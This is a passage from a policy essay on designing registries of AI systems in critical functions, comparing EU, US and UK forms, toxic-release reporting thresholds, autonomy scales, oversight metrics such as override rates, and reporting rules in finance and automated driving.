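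Many systems that reach the market before then will be exempt, because the Act will apply to them only if their design changes significantly. A recital extends this exemption to every later copy of the same model. In 2029 a lender could buy a credit-scoring product that first went on sale in 2027, and the provider would not have to register it. Systems intended for public authorities lose the exemption on 2 August 2030. Companies update AI products often, so fewer systems should remain exempt over time, but providers have a reason to call each update minor.

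### The US test

US agencies face a much wider test. They must list every use of AI, including AI inside other software, unless an exclusion applies, and OMB tells them to err on the side of inclusion when they are unsure. They must report more about uses that qualify as high-impact AI. If an agency wrongly decides that a use is not high-impact, readers won't see its answers about testing and appeals, but they will still know that the use exists.

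The high-impact test is also harder to avoid than the EU's. Suppose a program summarises benefit claims for caseworkers, who make the decisions. Under the US test, the program is high-impact if its summaries are a principal basis for those decisions, even though a person makes them. In the EU, the provider could argue that the program only does preparatory work for a human assessment, which is one of the Act's grounds for treating a listed system as not high-risk.

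The high-impact category has changed with the administration. According to FedScoop's *The US government’s annual tally of AI uses is on its way*, about 16% of the uses that agencies reported for 2024 were "rights- and safety-impacting", the Biden administration's term. The examples of high-impact AI still include critical infrastructure, medical devices and biometric identification, but no longer mention election integrity or copying someone's voice or likeness without consent. The government published its instructions to agencies in earlier years, but FedScoop had to obtain the 2025 version independently. Without those instructions, outsiders can't judge whether an inventory is complete.

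### What happens just below a threshold

Neither the EU database nor the US inventory sets a minimum size for registration. A government that extended registration to private operators would probably face pressure to add one like the TRI's.

Suppose a plant uses 10,500 pounds of a solvent one year and 9,900 the next, and 5% of it escapes each year. Its releases fall by about 6%, from 525 pounds to 495. But because its use is now below the 10,000-pound reporting threshold, it files no report for the second year, and its reported releases fall by 100%.

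In a paper in EPA's *Corporate Environmental Behavior and the Effectiveness of Government Interventions* (2004), Lori Snyder (who later published as Lori Bennear) investigated how often this happens. She used data from Massachusetts, where plants report how much of a chemical they use as well as how much they release. Between 1990 and 1999, plants stopped reporting a chemical in 3,758 cases, and in 1,271 of these they answered an optional question on the state's form about the reason. In 844 of the cases with an answer, about two-thirds, the plant was still using the chemical in an amount below the threshold. Plants had switched to a different chemical in only 87 cases and had eliminated the chemical without a substitute in 60.

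Plants whose use was closer to the threshold were more likely to drop below it. Deliberate avoidance would produce this pattern, but so would chance, since a small dip in business can take a plant from 10,500 pounds to 9,900.

Snyder then estimated how much the missing reports could matter. Adding up TRI data in effect treats a plant's releases as zero once it stops reporting. She instead assumed that the plant keeps releasing the last amount it reported indefinitely. On that assumption, about 40% of the fall in reported releases in Massachusetts was artificial. The published version, Bennear's *What do we really know?* (2008), gives the same figure. It also reports that analysts who rank plants by their releases and divide them into four equal groups may put a plant in the wrong group up to 45% of the time.

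The 40% is an upper limit, since some of the plants must have kept cutting their releases after they stopped reporting. The true figure may not be much lower, though. In 287 cases a plant dropped below the threshold and later resumed reporting, and its releases were then 796 pounds higher on average than in its last report before the gap. But plants that hover around the threshold may not be typical of those that stay below it. The federal forms don't cover how much of a chemical a plant uses, so nobody can repeat the calculation nationwide.

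A lower threshold limits the problem, because a plant that drops out can use no more than the threshold amount. EPA has lowered the threshold for some of the most hazardous substances, to 10 pounds for mercury in 2000 and 100 pounds for lead in 2001 (Bennear 2008, slides). The lead rule is the one that Nancy Klinefelter's ceramics firm found so burdensome.

### The 2006 rule and the short form

A government can also ask small operators for less detail instead of exempting them. The TRI has a short form, Form A, which names the plant and the chemical but gives no quantities. From 1995, plants that released no more than 500 pounds of a chemical could use this form. In December 2006, after pressure from OMB to reduce paperwork, EPA raised the limit to 2,000 pounds for most chemicals.

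EPA defended the change by saying it affected less than 1% of the pounds of chemicals released nationally. *Toxic Chemical Releases* (2007), by GAO, the office that audits federal agencies for Congress, found that more than 22,000 of nearly 79,000 detailed reports could disappear and that over 3,500 plants would no longer have to give any figures. Several states, including California and New Jersey, could lose up to a third of their detailed reports. Both calculations can be right, because small releases add little to a national total but may be the only ones in a town.

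The short form also made the remaining data less accurate. EPA enters each short form in its database at the midpoint of the permitted range, and that midpoint rose from 250 pounds to 1,000. EPA would now record a plant that released 100 pounds as having released 1,000.

In return, EPA expected industry to save about $6 million a year, or 3% of the time it spent on the programme. That is roughly $270 for each detailed report lost. GAO thought the $6 million estimate was too high, since EPA's newer estimates implied savings about 25% lower. By EPA's estimate, its filing software had already cut the work by 15% without removing any information. EPA's working group had earlier dropped the idea of raising the limit for these chemicals because of its effect on the data. More than 100,000 people and organisations commented on EPA's wider plans to cut reporting, and about 30 were in favour. GAO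 suggested that Congress consider reversing the change, and Congress reversed it in 2009.

For 20 everyday uses of AI in the US inventory, an agency now only certifies each year which ones it has, because OMB considers it impracticable to list every use of commercial software. This is sensible for booking travel or summarising long reports, but the 20 also include security controls for information systems and the transcription of interviews. A single line can represent a trial in one office or a tool that every employee uses, and an agency that moved 30 separate entries onto this list would appear to have reduced its use of AI. The main safeguard, the separate listing of high-impact uses, works only if agencies classify their uses correctly.

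### A threshold based on people affected

For AI, the obvious counterpart to pounds is the number of people a system affects. Suppose a registry covers private systems that affect at least 10,000 people a year. An insurer's claims model handles 10,500 claimants one year and 9,900 the next, so the insurer stops filing. The registry then shows a drop of 10,500 in the number of people whose claims go through AI, although the actual drop is 600.

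A company can also divide people between systems more easily than it can hide a solvent. The insurer could split its model into one version for cars and another for homes, each with about 5,000 claimants, and neither would reach the threshold. Or it might count only the claimants the model advised it to refuse. A workable rule would have to define who counts as affected and combine the counts for all the versions a company uses for the same function.

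Even an honest count of the people a system affects can be a poor measure of its danger. A model that advises doctors on which 300 psychiatric patients to detain matters more than one that suggests songs to three million listeners. Control software at a waterworks may harm nobody for years and then harm a whole city in one day. The threshold should therefore depend on the system's function, as the TRI's thresholds depend on the chemical. Where one error can kill or imprison someone, every system should probably have to be registered, however few people it affects.

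If a threshold is unavoidable, operators that fall below it could keep filing a short entry for two more years, explaining why their numbers dropped. Readers could then tell whether a system had been switched off or had only shrunk. The explanation would have to be compulsory, since plants in Massachusetts left that question blank in two-thirds of cases.

### Exemptions and self-classification

Some exemptions cover whole areas of government. The AI Act does not apply to AI exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the US inventory leaves out the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and most research. Under OMB's rules, a research project must still be listed if its purpose is to build a tool for the agency or if it already significantly influences decisions about individuals. Readers can tell that these areas are missing, but when each company decides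 for itself whether it is exempt, they can't tell what has been left out unless the company must register its decision.

The AI Act relies heavily on providers to judge whether their own systems are high-risk. Under Article 6(3), a system on the Act's high-risk list is exempt if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. The provider must show that the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already completed, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human review, or prepares for an assessment. A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. The provider makes this judgement before the system goes on sale and must keep a written assessment to show authorities on request.

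This saves officials a lot of time. No authority could examine every product, and the provider knows its own product best. A tool that converts application forms into a standard layout hardly needs to meet every duty that applies to high-risk systems.

But the provider also has the most to gain from a lenient answer, which spares it duties such as risk management and technical documentation. Its description of a product can understate how customers use it. The provider of the benefit-claims program may write that the program prepares files for human review. If busy caseworkers read only the summary, omitting a sentence about a claimant's illness can decide the case.

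Article 49(2) makes this kind of gaming riskier, because providers must register a listed system even if they judge it not to be high-risk. In November 2025 the Commission proposed deleting this requirement. *AI Omnibus* (2026), by the European digital rights network EDRi, describes a protest letter from 60 organisations, public authorities and individuals. They argued that the deletion could turn the Act into a form of self-regulation, and that it would save each company only about €100 by the Commission's own estimate. The complaint about self-regulation was slightly overstated, since Article 6(4) separately requires providers to put their assessment in writing. Without registration, though, an authority may not know that a system exists, and so can't ask to see its assessment.

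The European Union's final amending regulation kept the registration requirement. According to one of its recitals, registering these systems remains crucial for market surveillance and public accountability. Legislators removed two of the nine items on the form: the provider's short summary of its reasons and the list of countries where the system is available. The provider must still identify itself and the system, describe the intended purpose and name the condition in Article 6(3) that it relies on.

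That is enough for an inspector to compare rival products. If nine providers register their claims programs as high-risk and a tenth says its own only prepares for an assessment, the inspector has a reason to contact the tenth first. A competitor can make the same comparison and complain. The two deletions slow the inspector down, who must now write to the provider for its reasons. They also prevent a national authority from picking out the products on sale in its own country. The deletions can't have saved much work, since providers still have to write down their reasons.

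Article 49(2) also leaves a gap for infrastructure because it applies only to systems on the Act's list. If the provider of the traffic-light software concludes that the software is not a safety component, it is not on the list and does not have to be registered. A registry of critical functions could close this gap by requiring a short entry for any AI that helps run a listed service, along with the provider's reason for not treating it as a safety component.

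The US rules require agencies to put more of their exceptions on record. If an agency's chief AI officer waives one of the safeguards for high-impact AI, the agency must tell OMB within 30 days and publish a summary with the justification. If the use is secret, the agency must still publish how many safeguards it has waived. An agency that uses no AI must post a notice saying this on its website, so a missing inventory means the agency has failed to file.

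## Choosing which facts to record about each system

Each question on a registry form takes time to answer. According to guidance on the UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), writing one record takes about three to five hours after the team has gathered the information. Governments have not settled on how much information to ask for. Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026), in *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*, counted 10 fields in the 2023 US inventory, 62 in 2024 and 36 in 2025.

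A drawback of short forms is that readers can't tell from a published record which questions the form left out. Das and Guha distinguish fields that a form never contained from fields that an organisation left blank, which readers can see and ask about.

Most forms cover what a system is for and who runs it. To judge how much harm a fault could do, a regulator also needs to know how much work the system does, how freely it acts and how the organisation would cope without it. For example, a hypothetical regional electricity operator uses AI for dispatch, which means telling power stations and batteries how much to produce so that supply matches demand. The system issues 40,000 adjustments a month, and 92% of them take effect without anyone's approval. A registry that only counted systems would record this one as a single entry and leave out those details.

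### Scale

A count of entries in the US inventory reveals little about how much agencies use AI. PATTERN, a tool that scores prisoners' risk of reoffending, had two entries for 2025 because two parts of the Justice Department reported it. In a separate file on commercial software, 37 of 45 agencies named Microsoft Copilot, but the file gives no figure for volume of use. The share of agencies reporting that they use commercial AI to summarise long reports rose from 39.0% to 86.7% in a year, but Das and colleagues think some of the rise came from the new format, which lets an agency answer once for all its offices. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop that growth in the whole inventory probably reflected both better reporting and new uses. She also cited NASA, whose list had grown far more than most.

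The number of decisions per month is a better measure. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Standard v1.1* (2021) has a field for frequency of usage and gives decisions per month as an example, though it does not mark the field as required. However, a decision is hard to define. A scheduling program that recalculates the output of 200 power stations every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day if each recalculation counts as one, or 57,600 if each station's new figure counts separately. An operator could honestly report either number, so the form has to define a decision for each function. For dispatch, it could be one instruction to one plant.

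The deployer can usually get this figure from its own logs, but the supplier of the underlying model often can't. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explains in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that it has no reliable way to group the separate requests it receives from customers' software into sessions of work. A single loan decision might take one request or fifty.

A count of decisions also gives a parking reminder the same weight as an eviction notice, so the form needs a second figure, the number of different people whose treatment or service depends on the system in a year. Someone with six benefit decisions counts once. A benefits agency can work this out from its case files. An electricity operator can only give the number of people it serves, which is how many a serious fault could affect, not how many the system has inconvenienced. The form should therefore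 require deployers to state whether they are counting people the system has made decisions about or people a fault could affect. Otherwise, a grid serving a million people will look a thousand times as harmful as a fraud model that has investigated a thousand.

The percentage of a function's work that AI does shows how much an organisation relies on it, which monthly usage counts do not. A tax office's chatbot might hold 100,000 conversations a month and still handle only 2% of enquiries, while a model that reads 400 scans a month might do all the screening at a small hospital. Only the deployer can calculate this percentage, and to do so it must also count the work people do without the system.

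The AI system's percentage share depends heavily on what is being counted. Suppose the invented operator issues 50,000 dispatch adjustments a month. The AI system accounts for 80% of them, but perhaps only 35% of the energy they move, because controllers still handle the largest power stations by hand. An operator could report the first figure to look modern or the second to avoid attention, so it is safer to ask for both.

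### Sector and function

Governments already classify businesses by their main activity, using codes such as NACE in the EU and NAICS in North America. A registry could reuse these codes with little extra work, because each operator already knows its code, which rarely changes. Researchers could also use the codes to link the registry to data on employment or accidents.

But an industry code describes the company, and a registry of critical functions is about tasks. The invented operator's dispatch system would have the same code as its billing chatbot. A software company that runs control rooms for several waterworks would probably have a code for software, so a search for the water industry's code would miss it.

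The US form comes closer by listing topic areas for the use case, such as health, law enforcement and cybersecurity. But these are themes rather than functions, so "Energy and environment" could cover a program that controls part of a grid or one that counts birds. The EU form asks for a free-text description of the system's purpose and the functions it supports. This allows a precise answer but makes it hard to find every system that supports the water supply.

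Some evidence suggests that fixed lists produce more complete but vaguer answers than free text. In 2023, US agencies described their AI techniques in their own words, and Das and colleagues found that 44.4% of entries named a technique. In 2025, agencies chose from a list, and the share rose to 99.3%, though two more years of practice may explain some of the increase. Entries that might once have mentioned a convolutional neural network or a regression now gave only "classical machine learning" or "computer vision".

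A purpose-built list seems worthwhile for critical functions. It could be fairly short, with items such as balancing electricity supply, treating drinking water and sending out ambulances, plus a line of free text for the details. The registry could keep the industry code beside it without extra work. This field could mislead mainly through the operator's choice of item, since "demand forecasting" sounds less worrying than "balancing supply" and may be partly true. The sector's regulator knows the function well enough to correct such entries. Whoever maintains the list should also date each version, or a change in the categories will look like a change in how operators use AI.

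### Scales of autonomy

For decades, engineers have graded machines by how independently they operate. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank, who devised a ten-level scale for controlling undersea equipment remotely.

The best-known scale today is for driving and has six levels, defined by SAE International, an engineering standards body. At level 0 the driver does everything, perhaps with some warnings. At level 1 the car either steers or controls its speed, and at level 2 it does both, but the driver must keep watching the road. At level 3 the car drives itself in certain conditions, such as slow motorway traffic, and the driver must take over when alerted. At level 4 it can also bring itself to a safe stop without help, within its stated conditions. At level 5 it has no such limits and can drive wherever a person could.

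Two features of this driving automation scale would suit a registry. The level shows who has to deal with a failure, which is a person at level 3 and the system itself at level 4. Levels also come with conditions, so a claim of level 4 is incomplete without the streets and weather it applies to.

Cars have a single driver with a single task, however, and much of the AI in critical functions now consists of agents, systems that take actions through other software. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, grade agents by the role left to the user. They illustrate the levels with one request, for a report on the economic impact of generative AI:

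- **Level 1, operator.** The user plans and does the research. The agent suggests search terms or summarises an article when asked.
- **Level 2, collaborator.** The agent drafts a plan, the two divide the work, and the user can edit anything or take over at any time.
- **Level 3, consultant.** The agent leads and asks for the user's opinion. The user can pause it and request changes but can't take control.
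- **Level 4, approver.** The agent comes back only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants a signature for something consequential.
- **Level 5, observer.** The user can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch, and nothing else.

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice separate from ability. A crude agent that runs calculations unattended in the background has much more autonomy than a very capable one that must ask before every step. For a registry, this means that a model's test results can't be used to infer how independently it works.

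The same level number can mean different things on different scales. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares the five user roles with an earlier scale by Morris and colleagues (2023), in which the AI is a consultant at level 2 and a collaborator at level 3. The consultant on that earlier scale is the AI, which gives advice when a person asks for it, whereas Feng and colleagues use the term for the person. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) adds a scale from 0 to 4, so an entry that said only "level 4" could mean the most independent system on that scale or one below the middle of Sheridan and Verplank's.

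An autonomy level is a coarse description, even when the entry names the scale. The invented dispatch system is at level 4 in Feng and colleagues' scheme because controllers approve only the larger adjustments, and it would be at level 4 whether they approved half of all adjustments or one in a thousand. By analogy with the levels used for driving automation, it is closer to level 3, because people have to take over when it fails.

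### Why a product has no single level

In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) applied the five roles to 30 widely used agents, using public documents and correspondence with developers. Many products covered a range of levels. One chat product could be at level 1 in ordinary conversation and between levels 3 and 5 during a long research task. Business platforms were at level 1 or 2 while staff designed an agent with AI help, but the running agents often reached levels 3 to 5 because a new email or database change could trigger them with nobody involved. On one such platform, HubSpot's Breeze, actions need approval by default, but agents that start automatically can work without it.

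A developer could thus report a level that was accurate for its product but wrong for most of its customers. Developers' documents would not supply the missing information. Of the 30 agents, 20 had a documented way to pause or stop them, and four that acted autonomously had none. Twelve offered no monitoring of use, or only a notice when the user reached a limit. Staufer and colleagues read documents and did not run tests, so some of those four autonomous agents may well have an undocumented stop button. They also gave companies four weeks to correct the findings, and only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

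An agent's autonomy also changes with its user's experience. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks for approval of each action by default. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and that this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Over the same range, user interruptions rose from 5% of turns to around 9%. Experienced users had stopped checking every action and instead interrupted when something looked wrong.

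A form that asked only about approval would wrongly suggest that the experienced users had given up supervision, when they were intervening nearly twice as often. The data come from programmers using one product in late 2025 and early 2026, and control-room staff may behave quite differently.

Feng and colleagues suggest that an independent body could certify an agent's maximum level of autonomy. It would run the agent alone on a set of tasks, then add human help in stages until the agent passed. The certificate would lapse when the agent's tools or surroundings changed. This would be useful to buyers, but it would certify the product as the developer submitted it, and a registry needs to record how the deployer has set it up.

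### The question the United States dropped

The US Office of Management and Budget's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024) required agencies to say whether an AI system could "carry out a decision or action without direct human involvement" that could significantly affect rights or safety. The question applied only to uses categorized as rights-impacting or safety-impacting. According to Das and colleagues, more than 60% of the answers were "no".

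The 2025 form no longer includes the question about whether a person is involved before an output takes effect. OMB added questions for high-impact AI about whether operators have had enough training and whether the system has an appropriate fail-safe. Neither covers human involvement at that point. Agencies may still mention it in their descriptions, but Das and colleagues found that entries often named who could review an output and rarely described how that person weighed it against other evidence. One Homeland Security entry limited the use of a tool's results to investigative leads but did not describe how analysts judge a match.

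The 2024 question was unclear. An agency could truthfully answer "no" because a person approved every output, because the system could only give advice, or because its actions seemed too minor to count. "Direct human involvement" could mean studying a file for an hour or clicking on the four-hundredth alert of the day. Other registers are no clearer. To compare them, Das and Guha had to group "human review required", "human intervention" and "human involved in the final decision" under one heading, though a system could easily meet one description and not the others.

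### Recording what an inspector could observe

Some facts about autonomy don't depend on anyone's reading of a scale. The simplest is which actions the system may take without approval, and within what limits. The invented operator could write that its system may change a plant's output by up to 20 megawatts but may never shut one down. The deployer knows these limits because it set them, and an inspector can check them in the system's settings. It would also help to mark any action that nobody can undo, because prior approval matters most for those. In a sample of almost a million actions by its customers' agents, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% were irreversible.

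What a system is permitted to do without approval can differ from what happens in practice, so the form should also record the share of outputs that took effect without approval. At the invented operator, this share is 92%, or 36,800 adjustments a month. That could be harmless if the remaining 8% included every large change, but it would be much more worrying if controllers picked the 8% at random. Readers therefore need the list of limits to interpret the percentage.

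Another observable fact is how often people override the system. Suppose controllers reject 160 of the 3,200 adjustments they review in a month. That is 5% of the adjustments they reviewed but 0.4% of all those the system issued. If the form does not specify the denominator, some respondents will report the first figure and others the second.

A low override rate is also ambiguous, because the system may be very good or the staff may have stopped reading its output. Feng and colleagues raise the second possibility as an open problem for level 4 agents, whose users can gradually start approving whatever appears. The software can log how long staff spend on each approval, which could give a regulator some idea of which explanation is right. For example, it would be hard to justify approving a 300-megawatt change in three seconds.

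Recording overrides is of little use for systems that sort a queue. The US Social Security Administration has a model that picks out disability claims likely to succeed, so that staff can decide them quickly, and others that flag probable errors for closer review. A person makes every final decision, but if the model ranks a strong claim too low, no one sees an output to reject, and the claimant waits. Having staff review a random sample of the cases the model passed over would give a better figure.

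The last fact is the time available to intervene, from when an output becomes visible to when its effect is hard to reverse. Engineers at the deployer know this, sometimes with help from the supplier. The form should record the shortest time, because the dangerous cases are the fast ones and an average would hide them. Even the shortest time can overstate the staff's ability to intervene if they are busy. In the invented example, the operator's controllers have at least 30 seconds to stop an adjustment, but the system issues one about every 65 seconds, day and night, so a controller who tried to examine them all would have no time for other work.

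A single-number level is still useful for sorting thousands of entries, and a regulator could reasonably start with every system at levels 4 and 5. The registry should show the level beside the observable facts and name the scale, so that a reader who doubts the number can see what it is based on.

### Dependence

A deployer's own records should show who sold it a system. The US form asks for the vendor's name, whereas in 2024 it asked for contract numbers. The UK government also has a field for the supplier's official company registration number, if it has one. The number is useful because one company can appear under its brand, its parent's name and two spellings. EU financial firms already have to keep detailed registers of their technology suppliers.

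The name of the underlying model is harder to get. A hospital that buys a triage assistant from a small company may not know that the company rents a model from a much larger one. Nearly all of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues studied relied on three families of models: GPT, Claude and Gemini. A price rise, an outage or a bad update at one developer could affect otherwise unrelated products.

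No single operator can see how many others depend on the same model. Two hundred organisations could each report a different supplier and believe that they had spread the risk, and only someone who compared their records would notice that 150 of them relied on the same model. Of all the fields here, the underlying model is the one where a central registry adds most to what organisations already know. The comparison works only if everyone identifies models in the same way, with a version and a date. Nine of the 30 agents let customers choose among models from different developers, so the model in use may change when a customer changes a setting.

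Suppliers sometimes object that such details are commercial secrets. The UK government advises public bodies to take a reluctant supplier through the questions and explain that it need only give a general picture. In the EU, the name of a model's supplier should be easy to find. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation that amended the AI Act in July, keeps a requirement for a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies a model for it, so the provider will have the name on file.

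Systems from rival suppliers may share a data centre or a weather forecast feed as well as a model. If the form asked an open question about "other dependencies", respondents would probably either leave it blank or list every software library in the product. The form could instead ask which outside services would stop the system within an hour if they failed. Often only the supplier will know, and it may have to ask its own suppliers.

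The last fact to record is whether staff could run the function without the system, and for how long. This takes two numbers, the percentage of the normal work they could do and the number of hours they could keep doing it. The US form's question about a fail-safe does not cover this, because a grid-balancing system that switches itself off when it detects a fault has a fail-safe even if staff could not balance the grid without it.

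Control-room managers are the best people to ask how well staff could take over if the AI stopped, but their estimates are likely to be optimistic. Staff who remember the manual procedure retire, and those who remain get less practice as the AI does more. The fault that stops the AI may also blank the screens that people would need to do its work. An estimate is much more useful if the registry also records the date, length and conditions of the last drill.

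### What the EU, US and UK forms ask

The European Union's *Annex VIII* sets out what providers and public authorities must enter in the EU database. The provider's list for a high-risk system has thirteen items, including a certificate's details, a scanned copy of that certificate and a declaration that the product conforms to the rules. The list mostly covers whether the product was fit to sell and has little on what happens after the sale, and the 2026 amendments added nothing to it.

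The table compares the annex with the US form for 2025 and the UK standard. The UK column follows the 2021 version, which describes each field in detail. A summary by OECD OPSI, the OECD's observatory of public-sector innovation, describes a version with a section on technical specifications, which may well cover the model more fully than the 2021 version does.

| Fact | EU | US | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
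| Decisions per period | No | No | Yes, not marked as required |
| People affected | No | No | As an example of frequency of usage |
| Share of the function's work done by AI | **No** | **No** | **No** |
| Function | Free text | Topic list and free text | Free text |
| Actions allowed without approval | No | No, since 2025 | Partly, in a description of human decisions |
| Share of outputs overridden | **No** | **No** | **No** |
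| Time available to intervene | **No** | **No** | **No** |
| Supplier | Yes | Yes | Yes, with company number if available |
| Underlying model | No | Type of technique | Type of model |
| Shared components | No | No | Optional link to system design |
| Work staff could do without the system, and for how long | **No** | **No** | Only how people made the decision before |

None of the three forms has a field for the facts in bold, or for how much work staff could do today without the system. Some of this information may appear elsewhere. For example, the impact-assessment summaries that public authorities file in the EU might mention how many people a system affects, but a reader could not count on finding it there or being able to compare it across entries.

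The gaps may exist because these forms grew out of concern about fairness and openness in public services, where the purpose of a system and the right to appeal matter more than its speed or its fallback. The effort of recording facts does not explain all the gaps, since the US form asks for a system's expected benefits in free text, which takes longer to write than a number from a log and is harder to check.

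### A complete record for the invented operator

The record below is invented, including every figure in it. It covers one 30-day month.

| Field | Entry | Where the operator finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Critical function | Balancing electricity supply and demand | Regulator's list |
| Industry code | Electricity transmission | Business register |
| Decisions | 40,000 dispatch adjustments, each one instruction to one plant or battery | System log |
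| People the function serves | 1.2 million | Connection records |
| Share of the function's work | 80% of all adjustments, 35% of the energy they move | Dispatch log |
| Allowed without approval | Changes of up to 20 megawatts, but no shutdowns | System settings |
| Carried out without approval | 92% (36,800) | System log |
| Rejected on review | 160 of 3,200 (5%) | System log |
| Reversed afterwards | 110 of 36,800 (0.3%) | System log |
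| Shortest time to intervene | 30 seconds | Control-room engineers |
| Autonomy level | 4 of 5, user as approver | Operator's judgement |
| Supplier and product | Supplier A, dispatch software, version 4 | Contract |
| Underlying model | Supplier B's forecasting model, version 2 | Supplier A |
| Shared components | One data centre, one weather feed | Supplier A |
| Manual fallback | 60% of all adjustments for eight hours | Control-room manager |
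| Last drill | Three hours on a mild night in April | Drill report |
| Plan after eight hours | Neighbouring operator takes over dispatch | Mutual aid agreement |

Apart from the function, the supplier's answers and the manager's estimate, most of the record comes from logs, settings and files that the operator already keeps. The fallback entry is the one most worth checking. In a normal hour, the grid needs about 69 adjustments, and controllers make about 14 of them by hand. To do 60% of the work, they would have to make nearly 42 an hour, three times their usual number, which is presumably why the manager doubts that they could keep up that pace for more than a shift.

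The eight hours are also a guess, since the longest test lasted three hours, on a quiet night. The 60% figure does not show which adjustments would go undone. The lost 40% might mean some wasted fuel if controllers dealt with the largest plants first, but it might mean power cuts on a winter evening when demand was rising quickly. An inspector who read this entry would have good reason to ask for a longer drill in January.

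The plan for the ninth hour could fail if the neighbouring operator's record also names Supplier A and version 2 of the same model. A fault in that model could stop both systems on the same night, and the neighbour's controllers would be struggling with their own grid when the call for help arrived. Neither operator would have any reason to know that they share a model, but a regulator with both records could find out in a few minutes.

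## Reporting by private operators in finance, transport and medicine

In a few industries, private companies already have to give governments some of the facts an AI registry would need. Banks and insurers in the EU list the technology suppliers behind their critical functions. In the United States, carmakers and robotaxi companies report crashes that involve automated driving, and the Food and Drug Administration lists the AI medical devices it has authorised. These records cover contracts, crashes and products, but not how much work the AI does.

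### Technology suppliers in finance

DORA, the EU's law on information technology in finance, has applied since January 2025. It requires every financial firm it covers to keep a register of information, a structured list of its contracts for technology services. For each contract, the firm gives the supplier's name and official company code, the type of service and the function that depends on it, and says whether it considers that function critical or important. If it does, the firm must also say how hard the supplier would be to replace and whether it has an exit plan.

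In a voluntary trial that supervisors ran in 2024, only a small minority of the registers passed every automated check, though many of the rest failed just a few. The checks could detect problems such as empty mandatory fields and missing company codes, but not whether a firm had left out a supplier or understated its reliance on one.

The first full collection followed in spring 2025, when national authorities gathered the registers and passed them to the three European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs), the EU bodies for banking, insurance and securities markets. According to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), the ESAs used this data to identify suppliers critical to EU finance as a whole. They notified the companies they had provisionally chosen, gave them a chance to object, and published the final list on 18 November 2025.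 HSF Kramer's *European Supervisory Authorities reveal first CTPPs under DORA* lists 19 companies, whose services range from core infrastructure to business data.

No single bank could have compiled the list of 19 critical ICT suppliers from its own register. According to Morgan Lewis' *DORA EU regulators announce list of critical ICT third party providers* (2025), the authorities can now directly assess a designated supplier's risk management, including how it reports incidents, uses subcontractors and protects its systems.

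DORA's register is much less useful for finding AI. Its standard list of service types includes hosting, data analysis and software as a service, but has no category for AI. If a bank rents an AI fraud detector, the entry will look much like one for conventional fraud software. If the bank builds the detector itself and runs it on a rented cloud, the register will show only the cloud contract. The bank does not report how many payments the detector blocks or whether anyone reviews them in either case.

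Financial supervisors therefore rely largely on other sources, which are not yet good. The Financial Stability Board (2025), an international body that monitors risks to the financial system, found that authorities' monitoring of AI was still at an early stage, with gaps in the data and no standard categories. A&O Shearman's *FSB publishes report on monitoring AI adoption* (2025) adds that authorities lack an agreed definition of AI and have difficulty judging how critical an AI service is. DORA leaves each firm to judge which of its functions are critical.

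British financial supervisors ask firms directly about their use of AI. Financial Reporter's *75% of financial services firms using AI* summarises a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which found that 75% of firms were using AI, up from 58% in 2022. Outside suppliers provided a third of all use cases, compared with 17% in 2022. The three suppliers named most often in each category accounted for 73% of mentions for cloud services, 44% for models and 33% for data.

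If EU firms resemble British ones, about two-thirds of their AI use cases are not products bought from suppliers. For these, DORA's register of suppliers would list at most the computing services they run on. The share of use cases it captures should grow as firms buy more of their AI.

*Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (Bank of England, 2024) presents survey results that are anonymised and grouped by sector, so readers can't look up a particular bank or follow it from one survey to the next. Survey results also go out of date quickly. In *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*, Berchem (2026) encouraged firms to answer a new survey that closed on 31 July 2026, two years after the last one. The Bank has made AI a supervisory priority for 2026 (A&O Shearman, *BoE and PRA Response On AI In Financial Services*, 2026), and supervisors need the names of firms and systems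 to act on that priority.

### Crashes involving automated driving

The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has required crash reports since 2021 under a "standing general order". The order applies only to the companies it names, which numbered 106 in May 2026. It covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving within set conditions, and level 2 driver assistance, where the driver must still watch the road.

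NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) sets out the current crash-reporting rules. They cover crashes on public roads in which the vehicle's driving system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. The company has five days to report a crash if someone died or went to hospital, an air bag deployed, or the car hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, the five-day deadline also applies if a vehicle needed towing.

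Companies with automated driving systems must also report many less serious crashes by the middle of the following month. These include any crash expected to cause more than $1,000 in property damage. Below that amount, a company must report a crash only if its car was the only vehicle involved or hit something else. For example, it doesn't have to report a crash in which another driver bumps into its stationary robotaxi and does $600 of damage.

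The last exception dates from an amendment that took effect in June 2025. According to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, the amendment considerably eased some of the duties but kept the order's basic structure, despite speculation that the new administration would repeal it. NHTSA estimates that companies will now spend 19,208 hours a year on the reports, down from 31,319 under the earlier rules.

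Some of the cuts probably improved the data. Two companies involved in the same crash no longer both have to report it unless they have different information, which reduces double counting. But companies also no longer file reports for months without crashes, so an outsider can't tell such a month from one in which somebody forgot to file. Anyone who compares crash totals from before and after June 2025 will also see a drop unrelated to safety, much like the paper reductions in toxic releases.

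### Why crash counts need miles

A robotaxi company can report more crashes than another and still have a lower crash rate. If one company reports 60 crashes over 12 million miles in a year and another reports 20 over 2 million, the first has 5 crashes per million miles and the second has 10. Even these rates could mislead if the first company drives mostly on quiet suburban roads.

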